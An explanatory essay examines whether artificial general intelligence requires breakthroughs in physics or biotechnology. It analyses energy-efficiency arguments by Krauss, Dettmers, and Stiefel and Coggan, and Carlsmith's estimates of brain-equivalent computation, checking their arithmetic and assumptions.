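# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Must Wait for Breakthroughs in Physics or Biotechnology

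## The claim and the quantities it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. The human brain already does that work, and it runs on about 20 watts, roughly the draw of a small desk lamp. Computers need far more: a large supercomputer uses some 20 million watts. Some scientists and engineers have drawn a conclusion about timing from this contrast. Computers, they argue, must become thousands to millions of times more energy-efficient before AGI is possible, and only a breakthrough in physics or biotechnology can deliver such a gain, so AGI has to wait for the breakthrough. The physicist Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, gave a short version of the argument, and Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, a much longer one. It has five premises:

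1. AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain performs.
2. Present computers do that computation thousands to millions of times less efficiently than a brain does.
3. Engineers must close this gap before AGI can exist, or before anyone can afford to use it.
4. Ordinary chip engineering cannot close the gap.
5. Only new physics or new biotechnology can close it.

The conclusion is that breakthroughs in physics or biotechnology must come before AGI. It depends on all five premises, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

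Premise 1 is easy to accept without noticing, but Stiefel and Coggan state it outright. They hold that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computation of the same magnitude, and that clever programming cannot avoid this requirement. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, a reply to Krauss, calls it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task.

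Premise 3 has a strong version and a weaker one. Stiefel and Coggan defend the strong version, that the machine would need more power than an industrial country can generate and so could not run at all. The weaker version concerns price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, ask when AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They treat that as much harder to achieve than "expensive superhuman AGI", which could arrive well before it. If only the weaker version holds, the breakthroughs must precede cheap AGI, but expensive AGI could arrive before them.

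To establish premise 4, someone has to show that conventional chips, the silicon-transistor kind that run today's AI, will reach their limits before they match the brain. The brain's efficiency alone doesn't show this. The essay *Brain Efficiency* works through what would follow if the brain were already close to the practical physical limits of computation. Chips would then match it only near the end of Moore's law, the long-running trend by which manufacturers fit ever more transistors onto a chip, so AGI would come late but still by ordinary engineering. If the brain instead falls short of the limits by a factor of about a million, chips could overtake it and keep improving for perhaps two more decades.

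### Watts, joules and FLOP

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), the usual measure of a computer's energy efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that today's chips do about 10^13 FLOP/J. At that efficiency, a machine that draws 1,000 watts does 1,000 × 10^13 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

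A FLOP count does not reflect the length of the numbers involved, though operations on long, precise numbers take more circuitry and energy than operations on short ones. The benchmark behind the supercomputer rankings uses 64-bit numbers, while AI programs can use 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. The American supercomputer Frontier performs 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts, or about 5 × 10^10 FLOP/J. That is about 200 times lower than Forethought's figure, and number length accounts for much of the difference. A comparison between a computer and a brain can shift by two orders of magnitude depending on which computer the author picks.

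The brain's efficiency is harder to determine. Physiologists can measure the 20 watts it uses, but nobody can measure brain-equivalent computation, the FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does, and estimates of it differ enormously. The efficiency gap is how many times more energy a computer uses than the brain for the same amount of computation. If the right number is 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain works at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, and the gap between it and the 1,000-watt machine above is a factor of five. If the right number is 10^18 FLOP/s, the gap is a factor of 5,000. Any doubt about the estimate of brain computation therefore also applies to Premise 2. This is one reason published gaps range from about a million, in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), to 27 trillion, in Stiefel and Coggan.

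### The Landauer limit

Physics puts a floor under the energy cost of one particular step in computing, the erasure of information. A memory cell that holds either a 0 or a 1 can be in two possible states. When a computer resets the cell, it ends up in one known state whatever it held before, and the record of which it was has gone. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that uncertainty simply vanish. It has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961:

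E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), which links temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. The formula gives 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 kelvin) and almost exactly 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature. *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture notes, describes the limit as applying to a computer that "deletes data as it goes", for instance when it overwrites an old number in a storage slot with a new one. Experimenters first measured the heat from a single erased bit in 2012.

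To compare this floor with real chips, Forethought converts it into FLOP/J. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two of them into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about six and a half orders of magnitude above today's chips.

This is not a forecast. The formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit infinitely slowly, and faster erasure takes more. Present chips also use most of their energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* models these two uses separately. However, the floor covers only operations that lose information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle go below it.

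On this accounting, the limit applies to brains as well as chips, whatever makes the brain efficient. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Sandberg's essay gives 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses too low a value for the limit, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure.

### Four quantities that arguments run together

Energy per operation is the inverse of FLOP/J and is a property of the hardware. Premise 2 is about this quantity, the only one of the four to which the Landauer limit directly applies.

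The number of operations per task depends on the method. In Sandberg's example from neuroscience, the Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond, while a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. On the same chip, with the same FLOP/J, the simpler model uses about 90 times less energy. It may not keep everything that matters about a neuron, and the energy needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on whether it does. Programmers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance.

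The number of operations also depends on the stage of an AI system's life. The brain comparison in premise 1 is about inference, the computation done each time someone uses a finished model. Training, the one-time computation that produces the model, usually takes far more operations than any single use. In its summary of a report on brain computation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games of Go in training. Open Philanthropy adds that hardware equal to a brain's would not be enough without the right software.

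The cost per task includes chips, buildings and cooling as well as electricity. At an illustrative price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $25, the hourly wage in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' test, buys 250 kilowatt-hours. A machine could therefore draw 250,000 watts, or 12,500 times the power of a brain, before its electricity alone cost as much as the worker. The purchase price of the chips could easily push the total above $25 an hour at a lower power draw. A 10,000-fold gap in energy use does not imply a 10,000-fold gap in cost, because a brain's 20 watts is not the main expense of employing a person.

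Total power use is the power per machine multiplied by the number of machines. A 1,000-watt computer uses about as much power as a microwave oven, and a billion of them would use 10^12 watts, nearly the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan compare their estimates with that capacity, and their larger estimate is for a system that outperforms all eight billion human brains combined. The eight billion is an assumption about how much work the system must do and is unrelated to how well chips compute. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025.

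### What counts as a breakthrough

Premise 5 turns on the words "new physics", which people use for at least three different things.

One kind of breakthrough is the discovery of new laws of nature. The efficiency argument hardly needs it, because the known laws already allow computation millions of times more efficient than today's chips. When Stiefel and Coggan write that an AI takeover is unlikely without "significant changes in the physics of computation", they seem to mean a different way of building computers. They accept that a machine more intelligent than humans is possible in principle.

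In a more modest sense, a breakthrough is a new kind of device that works by known laws but does not rely on the silicon transistor. Krauss's demand for "essentially changing the way computers compute" fits this sense. Candidates include circuits that compute with light or magnetism, reversible computers and quantum computers. Sanders studied several of these as a doctoral researcher at Stanford, and later wrote with Allyn-Feuer that transistors have no real successor in sight. Such devices would raise FLOP/J, as premise 5 requires.

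People also use the phrase for a new source of energy. Speaking at Davos in January 2024 about the power that future AI will need, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough", and pointed to nuclear fusion and to cheaper solar power and storage, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). Fusion plants would not narrow the efficiency gap, but they would weaken premise 3 by making the gap easier to tolerate.

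The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes a different claim in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), that conscious understanding is not computation and depends on a physical process "beyond the physics we know now". He expects to find this process in a new theory of quantum measurement. If he is right, no improvement in FLOP/J would give a machine conscious understanding, and even a quantum computer would not be enough, because it too only computes.

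"Biotechnology" has two meanings in this debate. The literal one is using living cells to compute. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* coined its title phrase for a programme of computing with brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures of human brain cells. In *Biocomputing*, Spichak (2026) describes how scientists treat blood or skin cells with chemical factors until they revert to stem cells, let these develop over about a year, and connect the resulting tissue to a computer to see how it responds to electrical and chemical signals.

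The other meaning is learning enough about the brain to copy what makes it efficient. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. One of their examples is sparse activity. Neurons in the brain's cognitive areas are silent most of the time, while AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers whether or not most of them matter. The copy doesn't have to be alive, since Intel's Loihi 2, which they cite, is a silicon chip whose circuits communicate in brief spikes as neurons do. Premises 4 and 5 are therefore hard to separate, because an engineer can build an insight from biology in ordinary silicon and the result is still a conventional chip.

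## Three published versions of the argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this five-premise form. Three versions come close: a paragraph by Krauss in a collection of short essays, an internet forum comment by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, and the journal article by Stiefel and Coggan. The writers defend different premises and disagree about which breakthrough AGI must wait for.

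### Ten terawatts and forty doublings

In 2015, the website Edge asked scientists and writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" Krauss answered that, with the technology of the day, a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), which was within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. He put the brain's power use at about 10 watts, roughly a trillion times less.

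He then calculated when computers would close the gap, which would take 40 doublings of efficiency, a factor of 2^40 or about 1.1 × 10^12. Efficiency had doubled roughly every three years over the previous decade, so computers would match the brain after 40 × 3 = 120 years, in about 2135. Even this estimate assumed that Moore's law would hold throughout. Each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology, and he thought it extremely unlikely that engineers could manage 40 of them without changing how computers work.

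Krauss states premises 2 and 4 outright. His 10-terawatt figure assumes premise 1, but he gives neither the number of operations a mind performs nor the energy each one uses, so a reader cannot check it. He omits premise 3. The 120 years is the time a computer would need to get down to 10 watts, and he gives no reason why a thinking machine must use so little power. A machine that used 10 megawatts, half of what the supercomputer Frontier draws, would need only 20 doublings, or 60 years at his rate. On premise 5, he wants computers that work differently but does not say how, and his argument does not involve biology. Logistics aside, he sees "no other impediment in principle" to a self-aware machine.

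Sandberg, then at Oxford, began his reply by calculating the missing number, operations per second, which is power divided by energy per operation. He had earlier estimated that the world's computers together drew 2.5 terawatts and used 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for an average operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would support 10^13 / (2.5 × 10^-8) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Almost every estimate of brain computation he had collected was lower. The one exception in the same range came from Paul Thagard, who argued that the brain has far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to single protein molecules. Sandberg also pointed out that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech is a small part of what a brain does, but surely more than the hundred-billionth that such a high estimate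 would imply.

He also disputed the pace. In a 2011 paper, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues had found that the energy used per operation halves every 1.57 years, which would cut the 120 years to 63. But Krauss was describing the decade before 2015, and a 2011 paper on historical trends could not include the end of that decade. Both rates may be right, and if progress had slowed, the slower one is the better guide to later progress.

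His main objection is to premise 1. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because the computer works directly on a compact representation and the person has to use slow, general-purpose thought for each item. Artificial neural networks can also use mathematical operations, such as inverting a matrix, that neurons cannot carry out locally. A machine that reached human-level results by its own methods would not have to spend energy on billions of neural firings. On this view, the brain's 20 watts proves that such an efficient system can exist, but does not show how much power a different design would need.

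Sandberg also looked for a physical lower bound on energy use. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf had found that a simple model network loses about one bit of information per neuron per spike. With 10^11 neurons, each firing about once a second, a brain would lose 10^11 bits a second, and the Landauer limit for that many erasures is about 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses nearly eleven orders of magnitude more. If the computer must instead solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every synapse, a brain's 20 watts would cover fewer than ten bit erasures per FLOP, and the computer would be close to the Landauer limit. Thermodynamics therefore gives a useful lower bound only after somebody has decided which brain activity matters, and Sandberg admits that nobody can decide this without understanding intelligence. His reply leaves open how much energy AGI would need and gives no low estimate.

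### The same computation on a current chip

At 10^13 FLOP/J, Forethought's estimate for today's chips, 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take 40 megawatts, about the draw of two Frontier supercomputers. That is 4 million times the 10 watts Krauss gives for the brain, down from a trillion times in his calculation, and closing the gap would take 22 doublings instead of 40.

Most of that improvement comes from the choice of starting figure rather than from eleven years of engineering. The 25 nanojoules were an average over all the world's computers, many of them old. In a footnote, Sandberg gives a figure of 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP for the Nvidia Titan X, a good graphics card of the time. That is 625 times less, so a machine built from Titan X cards in 2016 would have needed 16 gigawatts, not 10 terawatts. Today's chips use 400 times less energy per FLOP than the Titan X, partly because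 of real progress and partly because they calculate with shorter numbers.

Frontier, which works with 64-bit numbers, would need about 8 gigawatts for the same 4 × 10^20 operations, and the gap would be a factor of 800 million. Which comparison is fairer depends on how precise the brain's operations are. The 25-nanojoule "operation" does not settle this because, as Sandberg notes, a processor operation may not correspond to a FLOP.

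An even weaker point in the redone calculation is its figure of 25 nanojoules per operation, which Krauss never mentioned. If he had more efficient chips in mind, his 10 terawatts corresponded to more computation, either 10^22 FLOP/s at one nanojoule per operation or 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s on Titan X cards. Today's chips would then need 1 gigawatt or 25 gigawatts, respectively. But the gap stays as large as he claimed only if the brain does far more computation than most researchers estimate.

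### Quantum computing or nothing

In 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, posted their probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive in a shared thread. Dettmers, then a doctoral student working on large language models and how to train them across many GPUs, wrote there that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning all non-quantum computers.

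He states premise 1 in a strong form, arguing that intelligence is a matter of computing capability. He says that the energy mammals can take in limits how intelligent they are, and that AI programs' growing need for computation shows the same pattern. In 2015 he had estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s, which Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, thinks is tens of thousands of times too high.

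Dettmers gives most of his attention to premise 4. Chipmakers cannot build structures smaller than atoms. A chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, so a silicon device packed as densely as a brain would overheat. Finer printed patterns have more defects, signals cannot travel faster than light, and on-chip memory does not get faster in proportion to its size. He expected chips to run into all these limits within a couple of years. He thought another two orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He returned to the limits of chips in a 2025 essay.

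He argues that using more chips helps only up to a point. Chips that work on one problem have to exchange data, and past a certain number of chips the exchange cancels the gain; adding GPUs can even slow training down. Better designs, such as networks that run only some of their parts on each input, might add another one or two orders of magnitude. His version of premise 3 is therefore that nobody could assemble a sufficiently powerful machine, whatever they were willing to pay.

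Dettmers rejects the biological route. To build a brain from living material, he says, engineers would have to understand it protein by protein and then coordinate the proteins from scratch. He argues that the measuring instruments are too large to fit enough of them around a dense bundle of proteins, and concludes that efficient biological computation is "not a physically plausible concept". That is literally false, because the brain is an efficient biological computer. He must mean that people cannot engineer one, but even this goes further than his reason supports. Scientists already grow living neural tissue, called brain organoids, without a map of every protein, because stem cells do the assembly.

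He sees quantum computing as "the only real possibility." Quantum bits lose their state easily, so a useful machine needs many extra ones to detect and repair errors. If that overhead grows exponentially, he expects quantum computers to help chemists but be useless for AI. If it grows more slowly, he expects them to overtake classical machines in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037. These dates rely on Neven's law, the conjecture that quantum computing power grows double-exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Engineers would still need a way to feed such a computer data fast enough, and he concedes that nobody knows what quantum AI algorithms would look like. His forecast for the arrival of AGI peaks in 2035–2037. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he would expect it never to come, and he moved the remaining probability to the years after 2100.

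Much of Dettmers's pessimism comes from his definition of AGI, which requires that it make no "silly" mistakes and always respond as a competent human would. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* attributes the large difference between his distribution and the others to this definition. The vote-weighted median of all 14 forecasts was June 2047. Dettmers wrote that he would roughly agree with another participant, Ethan Perez, whose median was 2046, if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average. His claim of physical impossibility applies only to the strict definition. An AI that did nearly all human cognitive work but sometimes made mistakes no person would make could fail that definition and still meet the looser one.

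Byrnes's post did not contest the hardware limits, but several readers did in the comments. One replied that people have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and that chips can keep getting cheaper as manufacturers gain experience even if their performance reaches a limit. Another noted that a start-up was selling an analog chip, one that computes with continuous electrical quantities, capable of about 10^14 operations per second. With a tenfold improvement, a million such chips would reach 10^21, and the largest supercomputer of the day already had about 159,000 processors. This calculation shows that the raw operations are within reach, but it has no bearing on the claim about networking, on which Dettmers relies most.

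### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan state all five premises, and they put numbers into a formula that anyone can rerun. They write about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine significantly more intelligent than humans, and estimate the power it would need:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

They call this the Erasi equation, for Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence, and compare it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a string of guesses. The terms are:

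- E_brain, the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
- f, how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. Their value is 2.7 × 10^13.
- G, the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, which they set at 8 × 10^9.
- s, the margin by which it must outdo them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

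The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts. If the machine has to outdo only one person, G is 1 and the product falls to 9.7 × 10^14 watts. Even that is about 800 times the roughly 1.2 × 10^12 watts the United States could generate in 2022.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which they take from the Blue Brain Project. This project at the Swiss university EPFL aimed to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scale the power to 2.7 gigawatts and divide by 12 watts. The simulation also needed more than eight hours, about 30,000 seconds, to simulate one second of brain activity, so they multiply by 30,000.

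Multiplying by the delay makes sense, because a computer that kept pace with the brain would have to use all that energy within the second. The article gives 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts as 9 × 10^8, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10^8. This correction lowers f to about 6.5 × 10^12, a quarter of the published value. The article's own figure for the energy needed to simulate one second of human thought, 7.7 × 10^13 joules, leads to the same result.

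The brain's efficiency cancels out of the equation. Since f is the computer's power divided by the brain's, E_brain × f is simply the computer's power. If a brain turned out to use 120 watts, f would be ten times smaller and the answer would be the same. The equation therefore multiplies the energy cost of one very detailed simulation by G and s.

Simulating a brain on a computer is a poor test of how efficiently chips think. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested reversing the test and asking how long a human takes to simulate a computer. Someone with a 20-watt brain who takes a minute to multiply two long numbers by hand uses 1,200 joules on an operation that a current chip does with about 10^-13 joules. By that test the brain is less efficient by a factor of 10^16, which is hundreds of times larger than the gap Stiefel and Coggan report in the brain's favour.

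They foresee part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but argue that highly simplified model neurons will not be enough. They allow that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it.

### Changing the inputs

Because the equation is a product, a tenfold change in f, G or s changes the answer tenfold. The table shows how much several changes affect the result, including the paper's own factor of 1,000.

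| Inputs | Power needed (watts) | Multiple of US generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| As published, G = 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 6.5 trillion |
| As published, G = 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 | 810 |
| G = 1, f ten times lower | 9.7 × 10^13 | 81 |
| G = 1, f with the division corrected | 2.3 × 10^14 | 190 |
| G = 1, published f lowered by their factor of 1,000 | 9.7 × 10^11 | 0.8 |
| G = 1, s = 1, f corrected and lowered by 1,000 | 7.8 × 10^10 | 0.06 |

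Only the last row bears on AGI, since it describes a machine that equals one person without surpassing anyone. Its 78 gigawatts would take the output of about 78 large nuclear reactors, which is impractical but well within what an industrial country can generate. Stiefel and Coggan, however, say that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement orders of magnitude above that capacity. The computer used for the simulation was also inefficient, at about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/J. Frontier is ten times as efficient on its benchmark, though it might not run a detailed brain simulation as efficiently.

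They would push f in the other direction, because the simulation leaves out learning, the glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and much of what goes on inside cells. For that reason they call their gap a lower bound. Each tenfold addition of detail would cancel a tenfold saving elsewhere. Sandberg left open the question of how much detail intelligence needs, and the equation takes the answer as an input.

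The choice of G matters even more to the headline figure. Stiefel and Coggan concede that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, but they offer no better multiplier and set G to the world population. That choice accounts for almost ten of the nearly thirteen orders of magnitude between their larger estimate and American generating capacity.

They speculate that only a machine that computes much as living tissue does could compete with a brain. It would not have to contain proteins or DNA, since other large organic molecules, arranged at several scales, might work. They expect building it to require some form of synthetic biology and name organoid research as a possible source of the breakthrough. First, they say, researchers would have to identify the "bioflop", their term for the basic operation of biological computing, which they suspect is continuous rather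 than digital.

Stiefel and Coggan see little hope for quantum computing in the foreseeable future, noting that D-Wave's 2,000-qubit machine, the state of the art in 2017, had too little capacity. They expect optical computing to speed up data movement but not calculation. Dettmers made the opposite choice, favoring quantum computing over biology. Anyone who rejected both quantum computing and biology, and also accepted premise 4, would have to conclude that AGI is impossible, a conclusion Stiefel and Coggan explicitly deny.

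## How much the brain computes and how far chips fall short

All three arguments depend on how much a brain computes, but only Dettmers estimates it, at 10^21 FLOP/s. Krauss gives no figure, and Stiefel and Coggan instead use the power draw of one very detailed simulation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the work for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

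Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He does not ask how many FLOP/s a brain performs, because brains do no floating-point arithmetic and "equivalent to the brain" is ambiguous. It could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do the brain's tasks by any method, the fewest that would do them in a brain-like way, or the number a practical training process would end up needing. He compares himself to a builder with only one bridge to study, who can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

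Premise 1 is about what AGI needs, so even a perfect answer to Carlsmith's question would give only an upper bound. That bound could still be close to the amount AGI actually needs. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. If so, a machine that had to do everything a brain can do would need nearly as much computation as the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

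### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce its abilities. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. When the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires too.

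The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith estimates that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. His rate is much lower than many older estimates assume, and he bases it largely on how much energy spikes use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

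The simplest model spends one FLOP each time a spike arrives at a synapse, adding the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage. The strength of a synapse seems to carry only about 5 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough. At the high end he allows 100 FLOP per arrival. That covers the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over some milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates at 40 FLOP, and leaves a margin for other complications. Multiplying by the number of arrivals per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

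A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to check each neuron 100 to 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened. One FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's simple model comes to about 10^15, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model to about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more complex than necessary.

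Learning, which changes the weights, is among his largest uncertainties. In the standard way of training artificial networks, the pass that adjusts the weights takes about as much computation as the pass that produces an answer, which suggests that learning roughly doubles the total. He also considers glia, hormone-like signals that spread between cells, direct electrical connections and the electric fields around neurons. Most of these are slower than synapses, affect whole groups of cells at once, or are less common. A non-neuronal cell, such as a glial cell, uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He concludes that none of these is likely to change the total much, and his overall range stays at 10^13 to 10^17.

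His estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, and any extra detail multiplies that figure.

Carlsmith also shows how the method can overshoot. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from the late 2010s, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Investigators who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so their estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates for the brain may be too high for a similar reason. In recordings from living brains, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables, and a program might need to track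 only those.

But a researcher can also count at the right level and still leave out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power can hardly be the reason. So although Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number stronger than those for a higher one, nobody has confirmed that any model in his range would do what a brain does.

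### Comparing parts of the brain with programs that do the same job

Carlsmith's functional method avoids that problem by starting from a part of the nervous system whose work a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries the result of ten edge or motion detections a second, and in his experience with robot vision each detection took about 100 calculations. The whole retina therefore needs 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations a second. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and a million times as many synapses, so scaling up the retina's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

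More recent work on the retina leads to much higher figures. Two groups trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that networks like these would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, and 10^16 to 10^20 when he scales them up to a brain. His retina estimate is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's. Part of the difference is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, the two jobs Moravec considered. The estimates also measure different things, since Moravec's is the computation needed to do those jobs and Carlsmith's is the computation needed to predict the retina's spikes.

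A comparison with image recognition suggests that predicting a retina's spikes takes more computation than doing what the retina does. One of the retinal networks uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to an image 50 pixels square. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts full-colour photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. It must do at least some of what a retina does, as well as much that a retina can't.

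The visual cortex does much more than name the objects in photographs, and it is hard to say what share of it does that. Carlsmith therefore treats the comparisons with image recognition as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. He treats the retinal networks as even weaker evidence that the range is much too low. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

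### A ceiling from heat and an estimate from communication

Carlsmith's limit method uses the Landauer limit to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. At 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of work, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s should be enough to match it. If it erases 8 bits, as an operation on 8-bit numbers does, the bound drops to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

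The argument's weak step is converting erasures to FLOP/s. Physics limits how much the brain can do, but a digital computer might need many FLOP to imitate a process that takes a cell almost no energy, such as two chemical signals adding together in a drop of fluid. Carlsmith does not regard the method as airtight, though several physicists and neuroscientists he consulted were confident in arguments of this kind.

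The remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Large computers often spend more time waiting for data than calculating, and a brain may have the same problem. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) therefore proposed measuring both in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast information moves around a network. Her organisation, AI Impacts, estimated the brain's speed at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The computers it looked at performed roughly 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so a computer that moved information as fast as a brain would typically do between 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

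Carlsmith reports these figures but did not check them. They also describe the arithmetic that usually comes with this much communication, and the brain's work may not require that arithmetic.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In 2020 a V100 chip, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, cost around $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had reached 4 × 10^17, so existing machines already covered the estimates he found most plausible. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

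### The case for a much larger number

The estimates above 10^17 mostly rest on the idea that a single neuron is itself a complicated computer. Its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals from other cells, can produce small spikes of their own and combine inputs in ways that simple addition does not capture. Eric Jonas, one of Carlsmith's experts, thought active dendrites might conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to a simple model's estimate of the computation involved.

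Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, built his figure on this idea. He followed a signal through a neuron stage by stage and compared each stage with an operation in a convolutional network, the kind of AI program that then led in image recognition. His estimate is a product:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Dettmers's estimate of how much the brain computes starts with the number of neurons and how many times a second each one computes. It then includes the synapses and dendritic branches on each neuron, with five recent moments for each synapse and branch. He thought the true number was higher because he had left out gene activity and other processes. From his estimate and the limits of high-performance computing, he concluded that a technological singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control, was unlikely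 this century. In a 2017 reply to a reader's comment, he said that AGI would take at least a hundred years and that he personally expected much longer.

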